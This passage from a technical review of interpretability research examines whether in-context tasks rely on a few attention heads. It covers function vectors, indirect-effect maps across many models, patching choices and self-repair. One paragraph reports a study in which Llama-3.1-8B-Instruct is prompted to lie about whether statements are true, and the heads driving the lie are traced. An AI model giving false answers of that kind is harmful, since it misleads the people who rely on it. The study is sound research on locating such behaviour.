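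No single head has a large effect. The strongest head in GPT-J has an average indirect effect of about 0.053, so restoring it raises the probability of the correct answer by about five percentage points on average. The maximum is lower in the larger models. The claim that a few heads carry the task therefore depends on the combined effect of the selected heads.

To test this, Todd and colleagues added up the average outputs of the selected heads $\mathcal A$ on intact prompts for a task $t$. The result is the function vector that gives FV heads their name:

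$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j)\,\in\,\mathcal A} \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

They then added $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 in GPT-J). They did this with two kinds of prompt that do not show the task, the shuffled prompt and a zero-shot prompt, which contains the question without any examples. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks without and with the vector.

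| Model | Shuffled, without | Shuffled, with | Zero-shot, without | Zero-shot, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The test questions were ones that GPT-J gets right when it sees ten proper examples. The 57.5% figure therefore means that the summed output of ten heads, with no examples, recovers more than half of what the model can do with examples. This is the strongest result for the view that only a few heads matter.

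Todd and colleagues also tried adding the average of the whole residual stream at one layer. This raised GPT-J's accuracy to 79.5% on shuffled prompts but only to 9.5% on zero-shot prompts, far below the accuracy with the function vector. The whole stream contains much besides the task, so selecting ten heads seems to isolate the information about the task.

The vectors also work in prompts unlike those they came from. Across 20 other prompt formats, they raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 32.3% to 76.2% with shuffled examples, and from 6.2% to 40.0% with no examples. GPT-J continues the sentence 'The word "x", means' with an antonym of x 1.5% of the time, but 55.2% of the time with the antonym vector. On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector averaged 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. Accuracy varied widely by task. In one set of GPT-J tests, it was 83.2% with the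 vector for capitals and only 19.7% with the one for past tenses.

The share of heads selected, about 2% in each model, is a rule of thumb and does not measure how concentrated the effect is. When Todd and colleagues increased the number of heads in GPT-J, zero-shot accuracy leveled off at around ten heads for most of the 18 tasks, although some tasks kept improving with more. For the larger models, they increased that number roughly in proportion to the total number of heads. The table of selected heads therefore cannot show whether the effect is equally concentrated in all five models.

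The success of function vectors evidently does not depend on moving head outputs to a different layer. A function vector adds the outputs of heads from many layers at a single layer, which never happens in normal use. The output of head 24-6, for example, enters GPT-J fifteen layers early. Todd and colleagues therefore also tried adding each head's average output at its own layer. On average this reached about the same peak accuracy, with better results on past tenses and worse ones on French. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) repeats the AIE selection in Gemma-2-2B, taking the top 10 of its 208 heads. There, adding each head's vector at its own layer worked better than adding their sum, with an average zero-shot score of 0.570 against 0.442.

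All these tests check whether the selected heads are sufficient, so a model might still perform the task without them, for instance by using backup heads. Function vectors also work poorly in some other models.

### Recent replications

Replacing the outputs of 10 or 30 heads might change a model's answer whichever heads they are, so random heads are an obvious control for results of this kind. *Representations in Motion* includes this control in a study of lying. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judges whether statements are true, either honestly or under a system prompt that tells it to lie. The experiment replaces a head's output in an honest run with its average output from the lying runs, and measures how far the logits of "True" and "False" shift. It covers 20 system prompts with up to 100 statements each.

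Most heads had almost no effect. The few with large effects were mainly in layers 13 to 15 of 32, about 41% to 47% of the way through the model. Patching a handful of the strongest heads together recovered most of the change in behaviour, while random sets of the same size had almost no effect, even at 30 heads.

The contrast is sharper than in the experiment by Li and colleagues, where intervening on 400 random connections did considerable damage. A stricter control would also draw the random heads from layers 13 to 15. Heads picked from the whole model would mostly be in other layers, so the comparison cannot show whether the effect depends on these particular heads or only on their layers.

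Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, computed the AIE in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and in Qwen2.5 7B and 72B. They used seven relations between words, such as cause and effect, each in three prompt formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice. Unlike Todd and colleagues, they corrupted the prompts by replacing the examples' inputs with unrelated words and keeping the answers ("House → Cold, Eagle → Small"). The AIEs still clustered at zero, with a long tail of a few high values.

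The same pattern appears in two models that take images as well as text, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B, which Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) studied in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*. Four example images show pairs of objects in the same relation, such as one above the other, and the model has to name the object that stands in that relation to a given object in a fifth image. In the corrupted prompts, each of the four examples shows a different relation. In both models, only a small group of heads in the intermediate layers had consistently high average indirect effects (AIEs).

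Function vectors built from 6 to 12 of these heads worked best, and adding more heads made them worse. This is consistent with the remaining heads contributing mostly noise, although summing over more heads may also disturb the residual stream more. The models are poor at the task, which limits what can be concluded from the test. With objects that had not appeared before, the vectors gave 11% accuracy in OpenFlamingo and 23.3% in Qwen3-VL, compared with 9.4% and 21.3% from examples in the prompt. Further training of the Qwen3-VL vector raised its accuracy to 72.2%, but a trained vector is no longer just the output of the selected heads, so the gain is weak evidence about those heads.

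### Why the middle layers might matter

A head can only move information that earlier layers have computed, and what it writes is useful only if later layers act on it. In the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", the model first has to relate "cold" to "hot". A head can then carry that relation from the examples to the last token, where later components apply it to "big" to get "small". A head in the first layer would have little more than the word "cold" to read, and if the head were in the last layer, almost no computation would remain after it to find the opposite of "big".

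Two findings fit this account. The ten selected heads in GPT-J attend mostly to the answers in the examples, where information about the task should be. When the prompt has no examples, adding the average residual stream at layer 12 of GPT-J makes the model produce antonyms 24.3% of the time, so the stream already contains information about the task by that layer.

The later layers also seem to apply the task. Todd and colleagues found that a function vector works well when they add it in the early or middle layers, but its effect drops to nearly zero about two thirds of the way through the model. In Llama 2 70B the drop comes after layer 48 of 80. If the vector only raised the scores of likely answers, it should work in the last layers too. On their project page, Todd and colleagues cite a similar result from Variengien and Winsor (2023), who found that the middle layers processed the task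 and later layers retrieved the matching item from the text.

A vector may work best at a different layer from the one its heads come from, so these tests only suggest how late a useful head can be. The gender-bias results bear on how early one can be. When Vig and colleagues patched neurons at the position of the profession word, the largest effects were in the embeddings and the first layer, far earlier than for heads. Associations between professions and gender are thus available from the start, before the heads that link a pronoun to a person.

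Studies that rank heads without measuring indirect effects also point to the middle layers, though less precisely. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), the layers most useful for predicting whether an answer is right have an average depth of 0.33 to 0.57, depending on the model and the questions. *Gaze Heads* (2026) looks for heads that attend to the part of an image the model is describing. In a 36-layer model, they lie mostly in layers 20 to 28, a depth of 0.56 to 0.78, which is much deeper than the strongest heads in GPT-NeoX. Both results are compatible with the argument from information flow, which gives a reason to expect little effect at the two ends of a model but no reason to expect the peak at any particular depth in between.

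### Whether averaging hides task-specific heads

The AIE averages over tasks, so GPT-J's map could show a few general heads even if each task relied mainly on its own heads.

Todd and colleagues also made a separate map of GPT-J for each task, and the strong heads look fairly consistent across tasks, though this is judged by eye rather than by a measure of overlap. The function vectors support this judgement. Todd and colleagues used the same ten heads for every task, chosen using abstractive tasks alone. These heads still gave working vectors for extractive tasks, in which the answer appears in the prompt, such as picking the one animal from a list of objects. If each task had depended mainly on its own heads, most of these vectors should have failed.

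In GPT-J, the vectors had little effect on four tasks: making a word's first letter lowercase, naming an athlete's sport, giving synonyms and judging the sentiment of a review. One possible reason is that these tasks depend on task-specific heads, so they would be a good place to look for such heads.

Averaging cannot explain the concentration in the multimodal models either, because Fu and colleagues made a separate map for each relation, and each map has only a few strong heads.

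Averaging over prompts could also hide differences between prompt formats. When Opiełka and colleagues patched head outputs from prompts in one format into prompts in another, they identified the same FV heads. But the outputs of those heads change with the format. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when taken from open questions and from multiple-choice prompts. In one test on Llama 3.1 70B, the antonym vector from open English questions made "sweet" much more likely as the answer to "salty", while the one from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket.

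The consistency does not extend to tasks that the prompt describes in words. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compares function vectors built from examples with those built from written instructions, and finds that they mostly involve different heads. Heads identified using instructions are also more useful for building vectors from examples than heads identified using examples are for building vectors from instructions. The maps by Todd and colleagues therefore show which heads are involved when the prompt gives examples, and a map of the same model and tasks based on instructions would probably highlight many others.

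## The case that the pattern differs from model to model

Todd and colleagues found a few heads with strong indirect effects in five models from three families: GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Llama 2. That is a small sample, and developers have since released many models with different architectures and far more training data. Da Silva and colleagues tested whether transformers generally concentrate a task in a few heads, using 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They found evidence of concentration for some models and tasks but not for others, and they found no feature of the models that explained the difference.

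### Function vectors in 36 models

The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, country capitals, and translation between English and each of French, German, Spanish and Italian, in both directions. (The detailed results for function vectors leave out Italian, which makes nine.) For each model and task, Da Silva and colleagues built a function vector $v_t$ from the $n$ heads with the highest indirect effects and added it to a zero-shot prompt at one layer:

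$$\mathbf{h}_\ell \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_\ell + \lambda\, v_t$$

The strength $\lambda$ makes the vector longer or shorter. They tried every layer, eight strengths from 0.5 to 64, and up to eight values of $n$ from 2 to 1,024. For a model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads, that gives 2,048 combinations per task. They measured accuracy on 50 word pairs and divided it by the model's 5-shot accuracy (its accuracy with five examples in the prompt).

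They also reported results for default settings close to those of Todd and colleagues. The default strength was 1, and the number of heads was 2 or 16 in models of up to 14 billion parameters and 2 or 64 in larger ones. For comparison, they tested task vectors, a related method that doesn't require choosing heads. A task vector is the whole residual stream at one layer, copied from a prompt with five examples into a zero-shot prompt. The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs that reached each level of 5-shot accuracy at the best settings.

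| Share of 5-shot accuracy | Function vector, default | Function vector, full search | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

With the default settings, only one pair in five reached 90% of 5-shot accuracy. The full search raised this to about half, but in 24% of the pairs even the best vector did not reach 50%.

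The search results overstate how well function vectors work. An accuracy of 50% measured on 50 word pairs has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the best of 2,048 combinations will score well partly by chance. The default results may slightly understate how well function vectors work in the largest models, since Todd and colleagues used 100 heads in Llama 2 70B and the default allows at most 64.

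The best layer and strength for the vector also varied between models and tasks, and some models did not respond to it at any layer. Results for the Gemma 2 models were mixed, and the 27-billion-parameter version did especially badly. The only pattern Da Silva and colleagues saw in the failures was that translation out of English worked poorly in many models.

### How many heads a task needs

The most striking contrast is between GPT-J and Mistral v0.3 7B on the task of naming a country's capital. In GPT-J, a vector built from only 2 of the 448 heads came close to the best accuracy achieved with any number of heads. In Mistral, the vector had no useful effect until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and accuracy continued to rise up to 512 heads, half of the total.

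Length alone is unlikely to fully explain why the Mistral vector needed more heads. Adding heads usually makes the vector longer, but going from 64 to 128 would normally at most double its length. When Da Silva and colleagues doubled the strength of the 64-head vector from 1 to 2, it still did not work.

The order in which they added the heads is harder to rule out as an explanation. They ranked heads by individual indirect effects, so a head that has a backup, or that works only together with another head, can get a low rank. Suppose ten heads carry the capitals task in Mistral, and one indispensable head ranks 100th. The vector would then fail with 64 heads and work with 128, even though 118 of the 128 were irrelevant. The result therefore shows that the top-ranked heads are not enough in this model, but not that the task is spread over 128 heads.

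The number of heads also depends on the task. Averaged over the models, vectors for antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation into English worked best with relatively few heads. Vectors for translation out of English worked better with 64 or 128 heads than with 2, 16 or 32. This may be because the model must also select the right output language, whereas English may be its default. A study that tested only antonyms and capitals would therefore show effects concentrated in fewer heads than one that tested translation into French.

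### The head maps of GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B

Da Silva and colleagues also published maps of the heads' indirect effects for two of the models, with a separate map for antonyms and each of six translation tasks. These maps are more direct evidence than the steering results because they show the effects themselves. In GPT-J, the same few heads stand out on every task, as Todd and colleagues had found. In Llama 3.1 8B, the pattern changes from task to task. The effects also seem to be smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, since its colour scale runs only to about 0.04, compared with about 0.10 for GPT-J.

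Indirect effects can be concentrated in a few heads on each task even if those heads differ between tasks. If each of the seven tasks relied on five heads of its own, every map would look concentrated, although no head served more than one task. The Llama maps are therefore stronger evidence against general-purpose heads than against concentration.

Even the evidence against general-purpose heads is mixed. In the same model, Opiełka and colleagues found a few heads with high average indirect effects even when they averaged over seven relations between words. Both results can hold if some of the model's heads serve many tasks and others only one or two.

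Small effects are also more vulnerable to noise. If the true effects of the leading heads differ by less than the sampling error, a different head will rank first in each map by chance. Comparing two maps of the same task, made with separate sets of prompts, would show how much of the variation is noise. Da Silva and colleagues judged the maps by eye and gave no measure of overlap between tasks. They chose the two models as representative examples and put the maps for the other models in an online code repository.

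### The search for an architectural cause

If the pattern really differs between models, something about the models should explain it. Da Silva and colleagues found no discernible relation between how well steering worked and a model's number of layers, attention heads or KV heads, vocabulary size, hidden layer size, attention type, activation function or context length.

The number of layers and heads does not explain the difference either. Eight of the 14 families include a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer. Among these models are Mistral v0.3 7B, which Da Silva and colleagues present as an unreliable case, and Llama 2 7B, which they use as the contrasting example from earlier work.

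The failure to find a cause is weak evidence that architecture has no effect. Thirteen of the 36 models use MHA and the other 23 use GQA, but the GQA models are mostly newer and were trained on more text. Pythia 6.9B, an MHA model, was trained on 300 billion tokens, while the Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA, were trained on 18 trillion. When so many features change together, a moderate effect of any one is hard to detect. Venkatesh, who compared fewer models by ablating heads, does attribute differences between families to GQA.

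Da Silva and colleagues suggest that the amount, quality and style of the training data may matter, but they lacked the computing resources to train models that differ in only one respect. Until someone does, it remains possible that two models with identical architectures would develop different head maps if trained on different text.

### Other reasons why steering can fail

Most of the evidence from the 36 models concerns steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. This is an indirect test of how effects are distributed across heads. A function vector works only if the selected heads carry the task, their summed output preserves it, and the layers after the insertion point can use it. If steering fails, any of these conditions may have failed, and only the first concerns the distribution of effects across heads.

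The task vector results are the best evidence that the other conditions matter. A task vector keeps the whole residual stream at one layer, so it cannot fail because a researcher picked too few heads. Yet task vectors fell short of 90% of 5-shot accuracy in 65% of the pairs. They also overwrite the model's own processing of the question up to that layer, so they can fail for reasons that do not apply to function vectors. Still, steering can clearly fail whether or not a model's heads are specialised.

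Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested another kind of vector, a difference between average activations on prompts with examples, which requires no selection of heads. The study covered 4,032 transfers between prompt templates, on 12 tasks and in six models, including Mistral v0.3 7B. Nadaf expected the task information to be missing wherever steering failed, and checked this with the logit lens, which multiplies a model's intermediate activations by its unembedding matrix to see which tokens they favour. The logit lens should then have failed in the same cases as steering, but it did not. A vector's failure to steer is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the information, and even weaker evidence that the information is spread over many heads.

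Even within one model, the same steering vector can be unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews cases where a vector helps on average but does nothing on some inputs and makes others worse. Vectors often fail on prompts unlike those they came from, and high steering strengths can degrade the text. Da Silva and colleagues took their vectors from prompts with ten examples and added them to prompts with none, so the change of prompt may explain some of the failures they found.

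Their own search supports this objection, because it raised the percentage of pairs that reached 90% from 20% to 52% without changing the models or their head maps. The search varied both the strength and the number of heads, so part of the gain may come from models that needed more heads, but the rest comes from better settings.

Success is also ambiguous, because a pair counts towards the 52% even if its best vector used 512 heads. The figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a task depends on a few heads.

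### A direct comparison of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5

A fairer test would compare head maps using the same task and the same corruption in every model. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for three Llama and three Qwen2.5 models, none of them post-trained. In its reverse-dictionary task, each example pairs a description with a word, such as "dried grape" with "raisin", and the model has to name what a final description refers to. The words came from a database of 1,854 everyday objects.

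They corrupted the prompts by replacing the descriptions in the examples, the words in the examples, or the final description, which they call the query. The replacements had the same number of tokens as the originals. For each head, they then restored the output from the intact prompt and measured the change in the log probability of the correct word.

They used a permutation test to decide which heads mattered. If a head had no real effect, a positive measurement would be as likely as a negative one, so flipping its sign at random should make no difference. They randomly flipped the signs of the measured effects 5,000 times and recorded the largest effect in the whole map each time. A head counted as significant if its measured effect exceeded 95% of these maxima, which limits the chance of even one false positive in a map to about 5%. This test is stricter than taking the top 2% of heads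 in every model, which selects 2% even when the effects are all noise.

When the corruption affected the examples, the significant heads were in the early to middle layers of the Llama models but in the middle to late layers of the Qwen2.5 models. The task, the kinds of corruption and the statistical test were the same for both families, so a difference in method cannot explain the difference in layers. Both families also use GQA, so using GQA cannot by itself explain it either.

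A second measurement, which doesn't use patching, supports the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues looked for a shared subspace, a set of directions in the residual stream that represents the relations between concepts similarly from one layer to the next. The table shows the layer where this subspace begins in each model. They count the embedding as layer 0, so layer 38 is the 38th layer of heads.

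| Model | Layers | Significant heads, corrupted examples | Shared subspace begins | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | layers 17–40 | layer 38 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | early to middle | layer 16 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | early to middle | layer 16 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | middle to late | layer 50 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | middle to late | layer 22 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | middle to late | layer 32 | 0.89 |

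The subspace begins about halfway through all three Llama models but more than three quarters of the way through all three Qwen2.5 models. Even between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which are similar in size, the starting points differ by 0.29 in relative depth. This is the best evidence that model families differ in where they process a task.

In all six models, however, the heads identified by corrupting the query were later than those identified by corrupting the examples, and the heads for corrupted descriptions overlapped substantially with those for corrupted words. The models thus all seem to combine the examples first and then apply the result to the query, but Qwen2.5 does this at a greater depth.

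These results are better evidence of where the effects are located than of how concentrated they are. A significant effect can be small, and a larger set of prompts would make more heads significant. The maps also cover only one task, so they cannot show whether Qwen2.5 uses the same heads for antonyms or translation. Xu and colleagues studied four other tasks, but for those they examined the shared subspace, not individual heads.

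### Post-training and fine-tuning

Models from the same family can also differ because of post-training, the training that turns a base model into one that follows instructions. Da Silva and colleagues studied 36 models, including 11 pairs of a base model and its post-trained version. On average, function vectors worked better in the post-trained versions, especially where they worked badly in the base model. The advantage was larger when the vector used many heads. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that post-training may give a model more distributed access to information.

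Task vectors showed the opposite pattern, performing the same or worse in most post-trained models. If post-training simply made task information easier to use, both kinds of vector should have improved. The results also varied widely between models and tasks. A post-trained model can still have a concentrated map, since the model in the lying experiment of *Representations in Motion* was post-trained.

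Research on fine-tuning, which trains a model further on a particular task, suggests that the model's existing structure mostly survives. Li and colleagues cite two examples. Prakash and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning can strengthen a model's existing mechanism for tracking entities instead of building a new one. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on mathematical tasks mainly rearranges the connections in a circuit rather than simply adding or removing components.

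Li and colleagues fine-tuned four small and medium-sized models on six datasets, two each for sentiment, question answering and translation. For the 400 connections with the highest EAP scores in each fine-tuned model, the normalised entropy over layers ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 across models and tasks. In a 32-layer model, an even spread over 4 layers would give 0.40, and an even spread over 13 would give 0.74. The connections are therefore much more concentrated for some combinations of model and task than for others, although they are never close to evenly spread over all layers.

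All of these values overstate how concentrated the connections are, because the cutoff at 400 connections removes the many weak ones in the other layers. The scores also include connections between MLPs, so a low entropy does not mean that a few heads account for most of the effect.

The number of attention heads that appear in the top 400 connections is closer to a measure of the head map:

| Model | Yelp (sentiment) | SST-2 (sentiment) | SQuAD (questions) | CoQA (questions) | KDE4 (translation) | Tatoeba (translation) |
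|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 101 | 80 | 98 | 109 | 99 | 93 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 112 | 83 | 97 | 110 | 116 | 75 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 151 | 146 | 158 | 162 | 167 | 132 |
| Llama-2-7B | 263 | 94 | 270 | 227 | 166 | 88 |

Comparing the rows would be misleading, since 400 connections are a much larger share of a small model. But within a row, the number of heads is fairly stable for Llama-3.2-1B and varies threefold for Llama-2-7B. In the largest model, the number differs even between the two sentiment datasets, with 263 heads for Yelp and 94 for SST-2. Its top connections for these datasets overlap by only 8% or 17%, depending on which dataset Li and colleagues used for fine-tuning, compared with 34% to 45% in the other three models. The pattern thus seems to depend on the data more in some models than in others.

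Each entry comes from a separately fine-tuned model, so the differences between datasets could reflect the fine-tuning as well as the task. Separating the two would require the scores from before fine-tuning, but Li and colleagues compare only other properties before and after. They found that the layers whose attention patterns changed most were often not the ones with the highest EAP scores, so a large change in attention doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning has moved the important heads.

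## The case that the pattern depends on how it is measured

Xu and colleagues used one method for every model they compared, but separate studies of different models rarely use the same one. If changing the method can change which heads in a single model show large indirect effects, some of the disagreement between studies about where those heads are may come from the methods, not the models.

Most of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small and the IOI task, because researchers can check a head map against the 2022 study of IOI, which describes what 26 of the model's 144 heads do in that task. In "After Anna and Tom reached the office, Tom handed the keys to", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "Tom" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads pass this information to the last position, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "Tom". The name movers copy "Anna" to the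 output, and two negative name movers lower the score of "Anna".

### Noise, swapped names and the choice of measure

Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "Tom" in 500 such prompts. They either replaced it with "Anna", which gives a normal sentence with the opposite answer, or added random noise to its embedding, with three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings. They then restored each head from the clean run and counted it as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. The table shows how many heads of each kind they detected.

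| Corruption and measure | Name movers (of 3) | Duplicate-token (of 2) | S-inhibition (of 4) | Negative name movers (of 2) | Induction (of 2) | Total (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name, probability | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Noise, probability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Swapped name, logit difference | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

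When effects are measured by probability, noise and name swaps each pick out six heads, but not the same six. Noise seems to do more than remove information. On clean prompts, the name mover heads attend to "Anna" with an average weight of 0.58. With noise, the average weights are 0.26 on "Anna" and 0.21 on "Tom". Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovers the whole logit difference after a name swap but only 49% of it after noise, so something later in the model is still disrupted. Noise also gives head 0-10 a negative effect on some measures, although this duplicate-token head helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping tokens where possible.

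The corruption method can also change how concentrated an effect looks. When Zhang and Nanda restored MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped tokens. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapped tokens gave the sharper peak.

Measuring effects by probability can miss negative heads because probability cannot fall below zero. After the name swap, the model gives "Anna" an average probability of 0.03, so no head can have an average effect below −0.03. The average effect over all heads is 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, which puts the threshold for detecting a negative head at 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. To reach it, a head would have to remove nine tenths of the remaining probability. Head 11-10, one of the negative name movers, has an effect of −0.022, so it goes undetected even though it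 removes almost three quarters of the probability. The logit difference has no such floor, and head 11-10 is detected when effects are measured that way. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Anna" fell to 0.0005 and neither negative name mover was detected using probability.

Accuracy has the same weakness. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), GPT-2 small gets none of 200 arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, but the log probability of the right answer can still change. Todd and colleagues measure the AIE in probabilities, but the problem affects their results less because shuffling only partly hides the task, so the probabilities can still fall somewhat.

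In defence of head maps, every head that Zhang and Nanda detected belongs to the known circuit, although their methods missed some heads and once got a sign wrong. Many of the misses can reasonably be explained by the choice of corruption, because different contrasts between prompts bring out different heads. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted "Anna" and the first "Tom" instead of the second "Tom", nearly every combination of methods found all three name movers. Even so, these differences make published maps hard to compare.

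### Compensation by later components

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how strongly later components compensate for an ablation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated whole attention layers, not single heads. For each layer, they compared the drop in the top token's logit with the layer's direct contribution, which is the amount its own output adds to that logit when later components are held fixed.

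For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though an ablation can also damage later computations. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more than before. Some late MLPs normally lower the top token's logit, and they lowered it less once the layer promoting that token was ablated. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, they explained 92% of the variance in how the downstream layers' contributions changed. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, was the cause, but this model was trained without it.

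Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the test on single heads with ordinary text, in models from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly across heads and tokens. On some tokens, ablating a useful head improved the prediction.

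Part of this repair involves no other head or MLP. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length, a step called LayerNorm. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by less and everything left in it counts for more. If $L$ is the original logit, $\Delta D$ the change in the head's direct contribution, and $S$ and $S'$ the divisors before and after, then for a head with nothing else downstream

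$$\Delta L = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)L + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

If the logit is 10, the head's lost contribution is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. A 2% change in scale therefore offsets almost two fifths of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm accounts for roughly 30% of self-repair.

There are also real backup heads, which look minor on a map of the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that the direct contribution of head 10-6 of GPT-2 small on IOI rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the main name movers are removed, while that of a random comparison head stays near zero.

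Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that compensation usually comes from components switching on after an ablation. They weakened a signal in small steps instead of deleting it, and measured how other components responded. Most responses were linear, which fits a component that always opposes the signal in proportion to its strength. Seven of the ten IOI heads their intervention could reach behaved this way. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to a logit and a component of this kind subtracts 0.3 in response. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 0.2, which is also the head's net contribution when nothing is ablated. On this account, the low ablation score is correct and the direct contribution overstates the head's effect.

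Ahmad and colleagues also found that renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This need not contradict Rushing and Nanda, because Ahmad and colleagues' main experiments disturbed only one or two neurons, which probably change the length of the residual stream much less than a whole head does. Both kinds of response can occur together. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one made backup heads contribute more and reduced the standing suppression by other heads almost to zero.

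Rushing and Nanda give the best reason not to worry too much about measurement error, which is that heads differ so much in importance that even a large proportional error seldom changes which ones rank highest. A head with ten times the effect of the next one would still have three times that head's effect after losing 70% of its own. But this argument holds only if the strongest heads don't lose far more of their effect than the others, and on IOI one of them does.

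### Corrupting and restoring give different rankings

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, scored every head twice, once by corrupting it on a clean prompt and once by restoring it on a corrupted prompt. Let $Y(p, q)$ be the logit difference when the model runs on prompt $p$ and the head's output comes from prompt $q$, with $c$ for the clean prompt and $k$ for the corrupted one. The gap between the two scores is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model:

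$$\text{interaction} = \underbrace{\big[Y(c,c) - Y(c,k)\big]}_{\text{corrupting}} - \underbrace{\big[Y(k,c) - Y(k,k)\big]}_{\text{restoring}}$$

The interaction is the effect of corrupting a head minus the effect of restoring it, and it would be zero if the head's contribution did not depend on what the other components were doing. For head 9-9 of GPT-2 small, a name mover, restoring gives 2.575 and corrupting gives 0.294, so the interaction is −2.281. This head ranks first of 144 by restoring and twelfth by corrupting. Four backup heads that behave like name movers drop from ranks 4–12 by restoring to ranks 15–128 by corrupting.

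The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads move in the opposite direction. They all rank in the top 26 when corrupted, but between 19th and 139th when restored. The corrupted prompts here use three unrelated names, so restoring an early head brings back its signal that a name is repeated while the rest of the model is still processing a sentence without a repeated name. The choice of method affects depth as well as rank. Induction head 5-5, at a depth of 0.42, is second by corrupting and nineteenth by restoring, while restoring gives more weight to head 9-9, at 0.75. Todd and colleagues restore, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe corrupting as the default in circuits research, so FV maps and circuit maps can disagree for this reason alone.

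How much the direction matters depends on how different the two prompts are. The table gives the rank correlation between the two scores over all heads.

| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word made singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
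| IOI, unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

A rank correlation gives every head the same weight, including the many with effects close to zero, whose order is mostly chance, so the low values overstate the disagreement about strong heads. Swapping names instead of using unrelated ones nearly removes the problem, but corrupting then no longer places any of the four induction heads in the top 26. A small interaction can therefore mean that the prompts are too similar to expose part of the mechanism.

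### Heads patched together

A claim that ten heads are responsible for a task is about their joint effect, and on IOI some of the heads have a larger joint effect than all of them together. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. By the usual measure of concentration, 18% of the heads would account for 129% of the effect. The other 118 heads help the model while the circuit is intact, and ablating them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they shift the output toward the wrong name, so ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.07.

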